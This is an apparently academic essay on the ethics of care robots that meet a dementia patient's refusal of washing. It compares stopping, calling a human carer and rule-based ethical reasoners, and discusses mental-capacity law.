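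But carers can also stop because it is convenient. Several of those interviewed thought that carers used the law as an excuse to skip mouth care they disliked anyway. Much of this criticism came from dental staff describing other people's work, so it may be unfair, but neglect of mouth care is certainly common. Earlier research cited by Zimmerman and colleagues found that 84% of dependent residents in long-term care received no mouth care, and that nursing assistants who did brush spent an average of 16 seconds on it. A carer who accepts every "no" will finish sooner than one who comes back three times. It is therefore sensible to demand better reasons for whichever choice saves the carer work, whether that is forcing the wash or leaving it.

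The Dutch carers often lacked the time to try again later, whereas a robot could return every half hour all day at little extra cost. A robot would therefore need to make many more gentle attempts than a busy nurse before force counted as a last resort. Its owner might still want the wash finished by nine, so the worry about convenience would remain.

### When a robot gives the care

Nordgren asks how carers should respond when a person refuses to have a robot. If the robot were in the person's best interests, he would allow carers to use information, rephrasing, persuasion and nudging, and perhaps incentives and appeals to authority. He opposes deceiving people into accepting a robot and thinks carers should probably not coerce them either. He thinks robots are neither essential nor beneficial enough to justify such methods, and that more help from human carers would be better. He does not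 discuss a robot that itself applies force.

On the best-interests view, nobody should force the hair wash, because it can wait. If weeks went by and her scalp became sore, the carers would have a reason to try harder, but would still have to start with gentler methods. Cleaning the wound, however, is urgent and essential, and her dementia is advanced, so if persuasion fails, the nurse may clean it with as little force as possible and leave the rest of the bath for another time.

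This doesn't mean the robot may do the same. When a nurse is in the room, force by a machine is usually avoidable, so using the robot fails the last-resort test even though the care itself passes. An exception would be a robot that made the cleaning quicker or gentler, perhaps by wiping while the nurse held the woman's hand and could stop the machine. Showing that benefit would require evidence from people who resist, because manikins don't.

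Nordgren's objection to robots is weakest when no human help is available. He accepts that a fall detector can become essential for someone with severe dementia who can no longer press an alarm button. If the person falls very often, he thinks even deception or coercion might be justified to install one. By the same reasoning, a robot could become essential if it were the only way to keep a wound clean, and carers might be justified in bringing it into the house over the woman's objections.

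Letting the robot hold her still goes further than using a fall detector, which works without touching anyone. During a struggle, a washing robot would have to judge whether the force was still slight and the cleaning still worth it. The nurse and daughter could agree in advance that the wound must be kept clean, but they could not know how frightened she would be at three in the morning. They might also be able to prevent the situation by arranging for someone to come at night. A family or care agency that leaves a robot in sole charge to save money is partly responsible for the lack of an alternative, and can't fairly use that lack to justify force.

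In rare cases, nobody can arrive in time and leaving the person without care would seriously harm her. A defender of best interests should accept that brief, slight force by a capable robot could then be the lesser evil. A mistake would also be most dangerous in these cases, because no one would be there to notice it.

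## The case for stopping and calling a human carer

A robot alone with the woman at three in the morning can stop and fetch a human carer instead of forcing the wash or leaving her soiled. Under this pause-and-escalate design, a robot may give care that a person accepts, but a human carer decides what happens when the person refuses. Unlike the strict stop rule, which requires only that the robot stop, this design also requires it to find a carer.

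The woman's push reveals little about why she is refusing care. Somebody has to find out her reason before weighing her refusal against the state of her skin. A robot is poor at both tasks and cannot be held responsible for the result. Detecting that something is wrong is much easier than understanding why, so it makes sense for the robot to detect the problem and for a person to do the rest.

In *Stakeholder Insights for Designing In-Home Social Robots for Dementia Disorientation Detection*, Akinrintoyo and Salomons (2026) interviewed 14 family carers and professionals about robots that would help people with dementia who lose track of time or place. Ten wanted the robot to bring in a human when there was danger or uncertainty. Those robots would talk to people rather than wash them, but the case for calling a human seems stronger when a robot is touching someone. Participants in *Human-Centered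 Reflections on Care Robots* (2026) also wanted human and clinical oversight, even though they thought a robot could be less invasive than a person in physically sensitive situations.

### From the push to the call

The closest published design is for dressing. *Hybrid Control Strategies for Safe and Adaptive Robot-Assisted Dressing* (Rafiq, James and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot arm that pulls a sleeve up a person's arm while measuring the force. The robot carries on if the force is up to 15 newtons, about the weight of 1.5 kg. It registers a possible snag between 15 and 35 newtons, and above 35 it stops and asks the wearer for help. The team deliberately caused snags in 12 trials, 31 of them severe. The wearers freed 25 of the severe snags and asked the robot to abandon the task for the other six. In three further trials without these safeguards, the force climbed to between 40 and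 60 newtons and the wearer had to hit the emergency stop every time.

The trials show that a robot can stop reliably when cloth catches. They don't show that it can recognise a refusal, because the only participants were two healthy, cooperative people from the research group. A frail woman's push might never reach 35 newtons, so a robot that relied on this threshold could go on washing her while she resisted. A trigger for refusal would also need to detect words, a turned head or a hand closing on the sponge. Wearable sensors might help. *Human-Centered Ambient and Wearable Sensing for Automated Monitoring in Dementia Care* (2026) describes a four-week study that used motion sensors on the wrists and ankles of 17 nursing-home residents to look for movements associated with agitation. But people can also refuse calmly, and the robot should stop then too.

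After stopping, the robot has to withdraw. In one logged trial, Rafiq's robot arm halted about five milliseconds after the force passed 35 newtons, and 0.4 seconds later it switched to a mode that let the wearer move it by hand. That is safer than freezing, since a rigid arm could trap the person's fingers. During a wash, the robot should then back away completely, because the arm may be what frightens them. It should move slowly enough not to scrape broken skin, and leave them covered and warm. Stopping halfway through a lift is harder, since letting go could drop them.

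The robot's reply to a refusal can respect it or start to undermine it. When a wearer reports pain, the dressing robot offers to continue more gently or to stop. It slows down each time the wearer asks, and if it cannot go any slower, it ends the task and says it will call for assistance. Two of three trials ended that way. This approach suits a clear-headed adult who can type replies, as the participants did. But a woman with advanced dementia who has already said no does not need the robot to offer to continue more slowly.

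Other robots are built to persist. *Assist-As-Needed* (Gangaraju, Inaparthy and colleagues, 2025) describes a humanoid that guides people with dementia through taking their pills. It repeats or rephrases an instruction when nobody answers, and its language model has prompts to keep reluctant users motivated. The team tested it first on healthy adults and people involved in dementia care. Repeating an instruction is sensible when someone has forgotten what to do, but after a refusal it amounts to the robot trying to change the person's decision, which the pause-and-escalate design reserves for a human carer.

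A better script would be short: "I've stopped. I'm asking your daughter to come." The robot should not explain why she needs the wash, since carers told Akinrintoyo and Salomons that a confused person can become overwhelmed or angry when corrected. It could also show the words on a large screen in case she cannot hear, which *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (2026) recommends as a fallback when speech fails.

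How the robot alerts a carer should depend on the urgency. Six of the carers interviewed by Akinrintoyo and Salomons wanted prompt, direct notice when they were needed, and one preferred a phone call because it would signal something urgent. The robot would be justified in waking the daughter about a soiled wound, but a message about unwashed hair can wait until breakfast. If the robot calls two people and they disagree, it needs a rule for whose answer takes priority.

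Norway's official form for a decision to force care on someone is a useful model for what the alert could contain. *Forced treatment and care in home-dwelling persons with dementia* (Gjellestad, Oksholm and Bruvik, 2020) reproduces the form, which covers the patient's health, her capacity to consent, attempts to build trust, what her family says she would have wanted, a time limit and the right to appeal. A robot could supply only part of this: the task, what she said or did, what it has already tried, and how she is lying now. It should leave the entry on capacity blank, because a tired carer who reads "lacks capacity" on a screen may well accept it without checking.

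The dressing robot gives up on a snag after 40 seconds, but a person needs longer to make a decision. The nurse could set the waiting time in advance, based on how much harm a delay would do. It could be a day for the hair wash, but it should be a few minutes for faeces on broken skin, after which the robot should try the next person on its list. If nobody answers, it should keep calling and not resume the wash. Whether it may summon emergency help against her wishes is a separate question.

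The robot may also offer the wash again. Experienced Belgian district nurses told Moermans and colleagues that they would leave and come back later. A robot can repeat an offer with so little effort that it needs a limit, because twenty offers in a day would wear her down. One more offer seems reasonable if the robot waits a while and changes something, such as using warmer water. If she refuses again, a person should look into the reason. *How Can We Improve Personal Care Interactions to Reduce Care Refusals* concludes that people with dementia are more likely to accept personal care when they trust the carer and feel safe, so she may accept the wash from her daughter even if she would refuse the robot again.

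The carer who answers may tell the robot to carry on, as the daughter and the nurse do in the example. A rule against the robot deciding on contested care leaves open whether it may carry out that care when someone else decides. Under a strict version of the rule, the robot resumes only if the woman now cooperates, and humans give any care over her refusal. A looser version lets the robot resume if a carer who is at the bedside and can stop it tells it to. The strict version is the better default, because otherwise the pause only serves to get a carer's confirmation. The looser one is defensible where the robot would clean the wound more gently than a nurse could alone.

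### Missed refusals and unnecessary calls

Engineers also have to decide how sensitive the trigger should be. Suppose robots in a care home attempt 100 washes in an eight-hour shift. People refuse 20 and accept 80, and each call takes a carer ten minutes. These numbers and those in the table are invented.

| Trigger | Refusals caught | Refusals overridden | False alarms | Calls per shift | Carer's time |
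|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very sensitive | 19 | 1 | 24 | 43 | 7 h 10 min |
| Moderate | 16 | 4 | 8 | 24 | 4 h |
| Insensitive | 10 | 10 | 2 | 12 | 2 h |

With the very sensitive trigger, the robot washes only one person against their will, but answering its calls takes one carer nearly a whole shift. With the insensitive trigger, the calls take her two hours, and the robot washes ten people against their will. If the carer has only four hours for calls, 19 of the very sensitive trigger's 43 calls go unanswered. If she answers in no particular order, about eight of those 19 are for people who refused, and about 11 are for people who were happy to be washed and have been left half-washed.

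Separating stopping from calling would partly solve this problem. The robot could stop at the slightest sign of refusal, wait, hold out the sponge, and resume only if the person clearly cooperates. If 20 of the 24 false alarms ended this way, the very sensitive trigger would produce 23 calls, fewer than the moderate one, and still override only one refusal. But some people who meant "no" might give in at the second offer because they are tired or frightened, and the robot's records would count them as false alarms.

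Research suggests that robots can work well when they ask for help selectively. Banerjee, Jenamani and colleagues (2024), in *To Ask or Not To Ask*, built a feeding robot that asks the user how to pick up a piece of food when its uncertainty outweighs the predicted burden of the question. In a study with 19 users, one of whom had severe mobility limitations, its success rate was 26% higher than that of a robot that never asked. Its effect on users' workload was 47% lower than that of a robot that always asked.

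In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026), 20 people supervised a four-legged robot exploring an outdoor site while they also checked photographs. A learned policy sent an average of 10.7 alerts per ten-minute session, compared with 17 under a fixed rule. The share of alerts that led to a useful intervention rose from 47% to 63%, and participants reported a lower workload.

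Neither robot was dealing with a refusal, and the training method could go badly wrong if engineers used it to teach a robot how to respond to one. Jiang and colleagues' system rewards the robot for requesting help if it explores more ground after the human steps in, and penalizes it if it doesn't. The equivalent for a washing robot would be cleaning more skin. If a nurse came, saw that the woman was terrified and left her alone, the robot would be penalized for the request and learn to call for help less often. A robot can learn when to ask about a stuck sleeve, but a fixed rule should require it to call a carer after a refusal.

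### What carers decide when it reaches them

Designing a robot to stop and call a human carer assumes that the carer will decide better than the robot would. The best evidence comes from home care without robots, where carers respond to refusals in very different ways.

In Belgium, the decision often leads to force. The district nurses Moermans and colleagues interviewed mostly did what families asked, even when they disagreed. One nurse said of working in someone else's home that "if the family says that's the rule, then that's the rule". Even when nurses helped make the decision, they and the family usually relied on past experience, and the person with dementia mostly had no say.

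The family carers Moermans and colleagues interviewed tended to put safety above the person's wishes after an incident such as an injury or a visit from the police, although some deliberately accepted the risk. A robot that called the daughter the week after her mother's fall might therefore get a different answer than it would have the week before the fall.

Gjellestad, Oksholm and colleagues (2022), in *Autonomy conquers all*, interviewed 18 Norwegian home-care nurses who were strongly committed to avoiding force and often gave less care as a result. One described a woman, once very particular about her appearance, who had not showered for over a year. Persuading her to accept even a hand wash could take 45 minutes. The nurses believed that only the general practitioner could authorise force, but doctors seldom did so, and nurses could wait an hour or indefinitely for a reply to their messages.

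Official records partly support this. In data from nine of Norway's 17 counties, Gjellestad and colleagues found only 108 formal decisions over two years to force care on people with dementia living at home, of which 17 concerned daily care such as washing. They put the rate at under 1%, compared with 5% to 52% in studies elsewhere that relied on carers' reports. They suspect that much force and much unmet need go unrecorded.

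The contrast between the countries comes partly from how researchers chose their participants, since the Belgian nurses all had recent experience of involuntary care. Even so, the same alert could plausibly lead to a nurse holding the woman's arms in one place and to months of missed washing in another. The value of pausing to call a carer therefore depends on how the people who respond handle refusal.

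### Force, habit and unanswered calls

Like the strict stop rule, this design may only mean that a human uses force instead of the robot, especially where the family has already decided. But a carer can do more than hold the woman still. Staff in a British nursing home, interviewed for *Stakeholder Perspectives on Identifying and Managing Comorbid Health Conditions*, said they first tried to calm distressed residents by holding their hands, sharing a cup of tea or going for a walk. In some cases the carer will have tea with the woman and wash her an hour later without force, which would be impossible if the robot had already pressed on.

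Each call also leaves a record, so a supervisor could see that the woman refuses every morning wash and move it to the evening. This only works if somebody reads the records. Nurses in one of the Norwegian focus groups had reported problems with home visits for years without hearing back from management.

A tired carer may also approve the robot's request out of habit. A Belgian nurse with 12 years' experience said that colleagues who had been there for 30 years were more likely to use involuntary care and asked fewer questions about it. Moermans and colleagues suggest that long exposure may have made them less aware of the harm. Being able to approve requests by phone in the middle of the night would make this habit even easier to fall into.

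Designers could leave out the button and require the carer to come to the bedside and give a reason. Her approval could apply to only one wash, whereas a formal Norwegian decision can last up to a year. These are good safeguards, but they take time. If they doubled the length of each call in the invented example to 20 minutes, four hours would be enough for only 12 calls, half the number that even the moderate trigger produces.

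The most serious objection to calling a carer is that nobody may come. Eight of the 14 people interviewed by Akinrintoyo and Salomons said disorientation was a particular problem at night, when there are few staff and the family is absent. Norwegian nurses described morning lists of 15 patients, six of whom might have dementia and resist help, with no time to go back to anyone. *Co-STAR* (2026) reports a similar problem in a one-week trial of a robot that gives mental exercises to people with dementia at home. Missed sessions coincided with carers being unavailable, and a man whose children seldom visited completed none.

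Defenders can make an available carer a condition of using the robot. A care agency would have to show how quickly someone can reach the bedside at night, and the robot would not start a hair wash unless a carer was on call. This works for care that can wait, but it helps much less with the wound, because the woman is already soiled and stays soiled if the robot doesn't start. If nobody answers its calls until morning, she is no better off than under the strict stop rule. Anyone who finds that unacceptable has to let the robot act on its own judgement in at least some emergencies, and then explain how it should weigh her refusal against the harm.

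## The case for letting the robot weigh autonomy against harm

An ethical reasoner would let the robot treat washing a soiled wound differently from washing hair, even when nobody answers its calls. A robot that always stops when the person refuses leaves the wound soiled if no one can take over, and one that always obeys the family forces a hair wash that could have waited. The right response seems to depend on how much harm a delay would do and how far the care would override the person's wishes. If software can compare these reliably, a robot that uses it should make fewer bad mistakes than one that follows a single fixed rule.

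Supporters also think a machine could be fairer than a carer. Much of the early work comes from Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher. They point out in Scientific American's *Robot Be Good* that people get carried away by emotion and favour themselves and those close to them. A robot's decision would not be swayed by the end of a shift or by embarrassment about a mother's greasy hair. But a robot can only be as impartial as the judgements people build into it.

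### From medication reminders to GenEth

One of the Andersons' early systems, MedEthEx (2006), was a prototype adviser for health workers whose patient had refused a recommended treatment. The worker could accept the refusal as final or try again to change the patient's mind. The Andersons treated this as a conflict between duties to prevent harm, do good and respect autonomy, any of which can sometimes override the others. They had a learning program derive a rule for resolving the conflict from cases in which people had already settled on the right answer. According to Scientific American, the rule was to challenge a patient's decision whenever accepting it would fail to prevent harm or would severely violate the duty to promote the patient's welfare.

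"Challenging" a decision here means raising the matter again. The Andersons assumed that the patient was a competent adult. Their rule would let a robot ask the woman to reconsider, but it doesn't justify holding her arm.

EthEl, their prototype eldercare system, applied the same method to medication reminders. They programmed the rule into Nao, a small humanoid robot. An overseer, typically a doctor, enters when the medicine is due, the most harm that missing it could do, the most good that taking it could do, and how long it would take for the harm to occur or the benefit to be lost. The robot recalculates its duty scores over time and gives a reminder once reminding scores better than waiting. It emails the overseer only when the patient could come to harm or lose considerable benefit. Reminding too often or emailing too soon counts against autonomy.

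The greatest possible harm from refusing the hair wash is close to zero, so a robot built this way would have no reason to email anyone. The harm from refusing wound care is serious and could come quickly, so the robot would contact the nurse almost at once. It would not touch her in either case, so EthEl is closer to a well-timed version of pause-and-escalate than to a robot that decides when to use force.

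Anderson and Anderson (2014), in *GenEth*, turned the method into a general tool for building such rules with ethicists. The ethicist first names the features of a situation that matter, such as harm, and each feature creates a duty to minimise or maximise it. Every action then gets a whole-number score on each duty, positive if it satisfies the duty and negative if it violates it. To compare two actions, the program subtracts the worse action's score on each duty from the better action's. The resulting list of differences is a "positive case", and subtracting the other way round gives a "negative case".

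The rule that GenEth learns consists of one or more clauses, each of which sets a lower bound on the difference for each duty. Action *a* is preferable to action *b* if at least one clause *j* satisfies

Δd<sub>i</sub> ≥ v<sub>i,j</sub> for every duty *i*,

where Δd<sub>i</sub> is *a*'s score on duty *i* minus *b*'s score, and v<sub>i,j</sub> is the lower bound. The program starts with bounds so low that every comparison passes, which makes all actions equally good. It then raises the bounds until no negative case passes. If this shuts out a positive case, the program adds another clause to let that case back in. It stops when every positive case passes and no negative case does.

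Balancing the duties is more complicated than giving each one a weight and adding up the results. The Andersons showed in their work on MedEthEx that simple weights could not capture how the duties interact.

### The two washes in numbers

In this invented example, an ethicist scores the washes on two duties, harm from −2 to +2 and autonomy from −1 to +1.

| Action | Preventing harm | Respecting autonomy |
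|---|---|---|
| Hair: carry on | 0 | −1 |
| Hair: stop | 0 | +1 |
| Wound: carry on | +2 | −1 |
| Wound: stop | −2 | +1 |

Suppose also that a panel of ethicists agrees that the robot should stop washing her hair but carry on cleaning the wound. The positive case for the hair is then stopping minus carrying on, which gives differences of 0 on harm and +2 on autonomy. The positive case for the wound is carrying on minus stopping, which gives +4 and −2. GenEth's procedure produces a rule with two clauses. One action is preferable to another if

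- its harm difference is at least 1, or
- its harm difference is at least −3 and its autonomy difference is at least −1.

The first clause favours whichever action prevents more harm. The second allows an action that better respects autonomy to be favoured instead, unless it is drastically worse on harm. For both washes, the clauses select the action the panel wanted.

Now suppose that her skin is red but not broken, and that carrying on scores +1 for harm and stopping scores −1. Carrying on passes the first clause because its harm difference is +2. Stopping passes the second because its differences are −2 for harm and +2 for autonomy. Each action counts as preferable to the other, so they tie, and the panel has to judge this case as well. If the panel favours carrying on, the harm bound in the second clause rises from −3 to −1. If it favours stopping, the harm bound in the first clause rises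 from 1 to 3. This one judgement therefore determines how the robot will handle many other cases of moderate harm.

Suppose the panel favours carrying on. The nurse and the daughter now score the original two washes separately, though both accept the same autonomy scores as before. The daughter thinks her mother's scalp is sore and needs washing, but she also fears that a struggle over the wound would tear the skin further.

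| Wash and scorer | Harm score for carrying on | Harm score for stopping | Harm difference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hair, nurse | 0 | 0 | 0 | Stop |
| Hair, daughter | +1 | −1 | +2 | Carry on |
| Wound, nurse | +2 | −2 | +4 | Carry on |
| Wound, daughter | −1 | −1 | 0 | Stop |

The same rule gives opposite answers for both washes. The daughter's worries are reasonable, and she may know her mother's scalp better than the nurse does. The arithmetic can't show whether she is right, so whoever enters the scores largely makes the decision.

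A less obvious problem with the example is that once the harm difference reaches 2, the robot carries on no matter how badly that scores on autonomy. It would respond the same way to a half-hearted push and a scream of terror. The panel could correct this by widening the autonomy scale and adding a case in which terror outweighs a moderate harm, but only if someone thought of such a case.

GenEth does help ethicists notice some omissions. If they give opposite answers to two cases with identical scores, the program detects the contradiction, and they have to add a missing feature or use a finer scale. For instance, two women might have equally greasy hair and push equally hard, but one might have been abused as a child. People can also inspect the finished rule. If the daughter asked why the robot had stopped, the software could show her the clause it applied and the training case behind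 it, while a nurse acting on instinct may find it harder to explain her decision.

### Do other ethicists agree?

Anderson and Anderson tested GenEth's rules with 28 multiple-choice questions about medication reminders, treatment refusals, search and rescue, and assisted driving. Five ethicists answered all of them, and 123 of their 140 answers (88%) matched GenEth's. That figure is slightly inflated because one of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed every time. The other four agreed on 95 of 112 answers (85%). About 60% of the questions were also training cases, so those questions tested whether other ethicists shared the judgements behind the rules more than whether the rules could handle new cases. Still, on every question, at least three of the five ethicists agreed with GenEth.

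They disagreed most about whether a health worker should try again to change the mind of a patient who refuses treatment. Of the four subjects, this is the closest to the woman's case, but it is much milder because it concerns persuasion. They would probably disagree more about force.

The Andersons themselves hold that machines should not make decisions on which ethicists disagree. By that standard, a robot should not decide in general when to override a refusal. A supporter could reply that ethicists who disagree about intermediate cases may still agree about extreme ones, and that a robot could act alone only in those. That is fair, but it limits the robot to the cases that need the least weighing.

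### A robot with adjustable values

If people score the same situation differently, each care home could set the robot's priorities. Ramanayake and Nallur (2024) simulated such a medication robot in *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants*. A resident postpones a reminder, then acknowledges it but doesn't take the medicine. The robot can report this to an off-site care worker, remind the resident again, or only record what happened.

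The software scores each option for well-being and autonomy. The well-being score depends on how important the medicine is and how many doses the resident has already missed. For autonomy, obeying the resident scores +1, and only recording the missed dose scores +0.5. A reminder scores −0.1 times the number of follow-ups so far. Disobeying the resident or reporting them scores −0.7, and physically restraining them, the worst possible violation, scores −1.

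The robot also has two fixed rules, to obey the resident and to report a dose that the resident has acknowledged but not taken. It can break a rule only if two conditions hold. First, similar past cases must support doing so, as judged by an eldercare practitioner with more than ten years' experience. Second, the action must fit the robot's "character", the settings for how much it prioritizes autonomy and well-being and how much risk it accepts.

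Ramanayake and Nallur compared robots with four different characters in six situations. When a missed dose could be fatal, as with insulin, all four robots reported it after the first broken acknowledgement. They differed more when the medicine mattered little and the resident had not missed a dose before. A robot set to favour autonomy and tolerate risk eventually just recorded the missed dose. One that favoured autonomy but avoided risk kept reminding the resident, and one that favoured well-being reported the resident after a second broken acknowledgement.

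Two ethicists rated every robot in every situation from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 5 (highly acceptable). Only one of the 48 ratings was below 3, for a robot that kept asking a resident to take a medicine of little importance. This suggests that repeated reminders can be objectionable even without force.

The ethicists took each robot's character into account in these ratings, so a high rating may mean only that a robot behaved consistently with its settings. One ethicist marked down two robots set to favour autonomy because they had followed expert opinion and reported a resident, when their character suggested they should have held back. A high rating doesn't show which settings a care home should choose, or whether the home should be choosing them for the woman at all.

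The ethicists did not judge restraint either, which has a score but is not among the robot's three options. If someone added it as a fourth, holding the woman's wrists would be only 0.3 points worse than telling a care worker that she had missed a pill. Few people would accept that comparison, so someone would need to widen the gap before using the scale for washing. Ramanayake and Nallur say that they deliberately simplified the system and do not intend it for real use.

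### Rules with exceptions

Other researchers avoid scores and write rules in near-ordinary language. They call these SLEEC rules, after the social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms they are meant to capture. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from a nursing home. The robot opens the curtains when a user asks. If she is undressed, it leaves them closed and explains why. If she is undressed but also highly distressed, it opens them.

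Troquard and colleagues translate such a rule into logic so that a computer can use it. "A unless B, in which case C" becomes two statements, "if B is false, do A" and "if B is true, do C". When several exceptions apply at once, the last one takes priority.

The order of the exceptions can therefore settle the whole dispute about the woman in the bed. Compare two possible rules:

- When a wash is due, wash her, unless she refuses, in which case stop, unless her wound is soiled, in which case clean it.
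- When a wash is due, wash her, unless her wound is soiled, in which case clean it, unless she refuses, in which case stop.

If she refuses and her wound is soiled, the first rule has the robot clean the wound and the second has the robot stop. Her daughter could read both rules and see the difference, which is a real advantage because she could hardly do that with a table of lower bounds. But the logic gives no reason to prefer either order.

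Rules can also conflict without their writers noticing. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with ALMI, a mobile robot with an arm that helps someone with mild cognitive and physical impairments to cook and can call the emergency services. One rule requires ALMI to call them within two minutes of a smoke alarm. Another requires a call within four minutes if ALMI finds the user on the floor, but if the user does not assent, ALMI must not call for a set period. This period is four minutes in the rule as listed, but three in the discussion of it.

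The two rules conflict whichever figure is used. Suppose the user falls and refuses help, and the smoke alarm goes off 30 seconds later. The robot must now call within two and a half minutes of the fall, but the refusal forbids any call until at least the third minute. Software that checks the rules in pairs found the conflict, and Calinescu and colleagues suggest cutting the ban to one minute, which would let the robot call in time to meet the fire deadline.

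This solution protects the user's autonomy less. After one minute, the fall rule no longer forbids the call, even if there is no fire and the user is still saying no. Keeping the longer ban and making an exception for smoke would be more precise. In Calinescu and colleagues' account of the robot in operation, the fire rule takes priority, so the shorter ban seems unnecessary.

A second check, on the rules as a whole, found a worse mistake. The original rule would have stopped the robot from calling for help when the user was unconscious, because an unconscious person cannot assent. The revised rule bans the call only if the user is responsive and does not assent. The robot therefore needs a new ability to check whether the user is responsive, such as by asking "Are you okay?" and detecting any response.

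The same mistake would be easy to make with a washing robot. A robot that needed positive assent before every wash could leave an unresponsive woman soiled, while one that treated silence as permission could wash a woman who had gone quiet because she was frightened. Software can detect the first fault before anyone is hurt, but only if someone has specified that unresponsive people still need washing.

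### Enforcing the rules while the robot works

A robot also has to follow its rules while it is busy with something else. In *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026) built a separate program to enforce the rules. It converts sensor readings into conditions such as "the user is not exercising", checks them against the rules, and sends the robot any action the rules require, which overrides whatever the robot had planned. Because the rules are separate from the rest of the software, a care home could change them without rebuilding the robot.

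The example is a humanoid robot that helps people with diabetes through diet and exercise in a rehabilitation centre. It has nine rules. For instance, if a patient stops exercising, the robot waits a minute and shows the next exercise. If the patient has done too few repetitions, it encourages them. If it has already encouraged them, it asks what they want to do, and if the exercise has caused a physical problem, it suspends the session and alerts a nurse.

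In 750 simulated cases, the program always selected the action the rules required. The team also demonstrated the exercise rule on a real humanoid. The program's average delay in the simulations was 76 milliseconds, which is short enough for deciding whether to call a nurse. But Rafiq and colleagues' dressing arm halted within about five milliseconds of detecting too much force. A washing robot should therefore keep that kind of emergency stop in the arm's own controls and use the slower program to choose what happens next.

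The perfect score measures only whether the program applied its rules correctly, so the rules themselves could still be bad. One rule has the robot encourage patients to continue when they complain of being tired during exercise, unless they have said they prefer to exercise in silence. Some patients would welcome this, but others would mean the complaint as a polite refusal, and a robot that reliably followed the rule would press them every time.

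### What the robot would need to know

De Sanctis and colleagues also fed the conditions directly into their simulated tests, so the robot didn't have to work out whether someone was tired or unwell. Dennis and Fisher (2018) found similar shortcuts when they reviewed the main ethical reasoners of the time in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*. The demonstrations either relied on very simple evidence or supplied the relevant facts in advance. For the woman in the bed, establishing the facts is most of the difficulty. The robot would have to detect the faeces, judge the state of her skin and tell fear from irritation before it could apply any rule.

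Assadi and Inverardi (2026), in *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*, try to fill part of this gap. The curtain rule makes an exception for someone who is "highly distressed", and they propose estimating distress from heart rate, blood pressure and body temperature, adjusted for age. They use fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true, so a person's distress can have any value from 0 to 1, which is more realistic than treating everyone as either distressed or calm. But an infected wound can cause a fever, which could make the woman look more distressed than she is, and some heart medicines slow the pulse and could hide her fear. A measure of distress would also miss a calm refusal.

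Asking her would sometimes work better than measuring her. Dennis and Fisher suggest that a reasoner may need to find out what someone wants, and how strongly, before deciding whether to intervene. They imagine a home robot that checks whether a smoker knows the risks and, if so, doesn't interfere. A clear-headed person could discuss a wash in this way, but a woman with advanced dementia may not be able to.

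These systems differ most from a washing robot in that they hardly ever handle anyone's body. They remind, coach, record, warn or call. The Andersons' later work, including *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2018), ran on both simulated and real robots, but in the version Dennis and Fisher describe, the robot chose among actions such as recharging, giving a reminder or notifying an overseer. A wrong choice usually leads to an annoyed resident or an unnecessary call.

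Washing is also harder to score because it takes time. A reminder is over in seconds, but during a wash the woman may become more frightened, the robot may have to press harder, and the skin may start to tear. Scores from before the first wipe would soon be out of date, so the robot would have to keep recalculating them. If they kept crossing a threshold, it might repeatedly stop and start while she struggled. To prevent this, a sensible design would let new scores stop a wash but never restart one.

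For now, an ethical reasoner is best suited to choosing among actions that don't override the woman's refusal. It could decide how long to wait before offering the wash again, or whether a soiled wound justifies waking the daughter. The evidence on reminders and alerts is fairly relevant to these choices, and mistakes would usually be easy to correct.

A defender could answer that this still leaves the woman lying in faeces at three in the morning when nobody responds, and that imperfect weighing is better than none. In the most plausible version, the nurse would examine the wound that evening, enter the harm scores herself, and strictly limit how hard and how long the robot could press. That would be safer than letting the robot score everything, although the nurse would then have done most of the weighing. The nurse could not enter the autonomy score in advance, because it depends partly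 on whether the woman's push that night expresses a decision she is able to make.

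## Whether a refusal expresses a decision the person can make

The woman's push at three in the morning might express a decision to stay unwashed or only a reaction to cold water. In English law, her refusal is binding, even for care of the wound, if she is able to make the decision; otherwise it is one consideration among several. Whether the robot should proceed therefore depends greatly on whether she has that ability, which experienced clinicians find difficult to judge.

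### The capacity test

The Mental Capacity Act 2005, which applies in England and Wales, presumes that every adult has capacity. Anyone who thinks otherwise must show that an impairment of the mind or brain leaves the person unable to do at least one of four things: understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate a decision. Retaining the information briefly can be enough. Carers must first take all practicable steps to help the person decide, and an unwise choice doesn't by itself prove incapacity.

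American clinicians generally use a similar test, which Bromwich and Millum (2026) call the "four abilities" model in *The Separate Grounds of Competence*. The patient must be able to communicate a choice, understand the information, appreciate what it means for her own situation, and reason about her options.

Capacity depends on the decision because some decisions involve far more information than others. In *A Local Authority v JB* (2021), the UK Supreme Court held that a court must identify the decision before working out what the person needs to understand. Many judges elsewhere also consider only whether a patient can make the decision at hand, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity*.

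A year or two before the night in question, the woman might have been able to refuse a shower but unable to decide about surgery on the same morning. If the nurse had offered her a shower, she would have needed to understand that it meant undressing and getting wet, and that without it she might itch or smell until the next day. She could have kept that in mind for a minute, thought about the cold bathroom and said no. To decide about surgery to close a pressure ulcer, she would have needed to understand the anaesthetic, the weeks of recovery and the risks of leaving the ulcer open, and she might have forgotten the start of the explanation before the nurse finished.

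Assessors can still set the standard too high for a simple decision. Bromwich and Millum imagine Medhi, a man with moderate dementia who has given blood for years and wants to do so again. A nurse offers to let him donate plasma instead, but he can't remember the difference long enough to compare the two. Under the four abilities model, somebody else would have to decide whether he gives blood, which Bromwich and Millum find counterintuitive. They agree that he shouldn't decide for himself whether to join an early trial of a cancer drug that he wrongly believes will cure him. Carers would make the same mistake with washing if they ignored a "no" from anyone who couldn't compare a shower with a bed bath.

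Navin, Brummett and Wasserman (2021), in *Three Kinds of Decision-Making Capacity for Refusing Medical Interventions*, argue that a refusal can have full authority without any such comparison. Their example is Mrs P, a 77-year-old with dementia and kidney disease who can't explain why she has a catheter in her chest but insists that she wants no more tubes or procedures. They think she may have the capacity to refuse if one burden of treatment is so unacceptable to her that no benefit could make up for it. Her doctors would have to confirm that she keeps giving the same reason, that it doesn't come from a delusion or pressure by others, and that she understands in general terms how serious the consequences could be.

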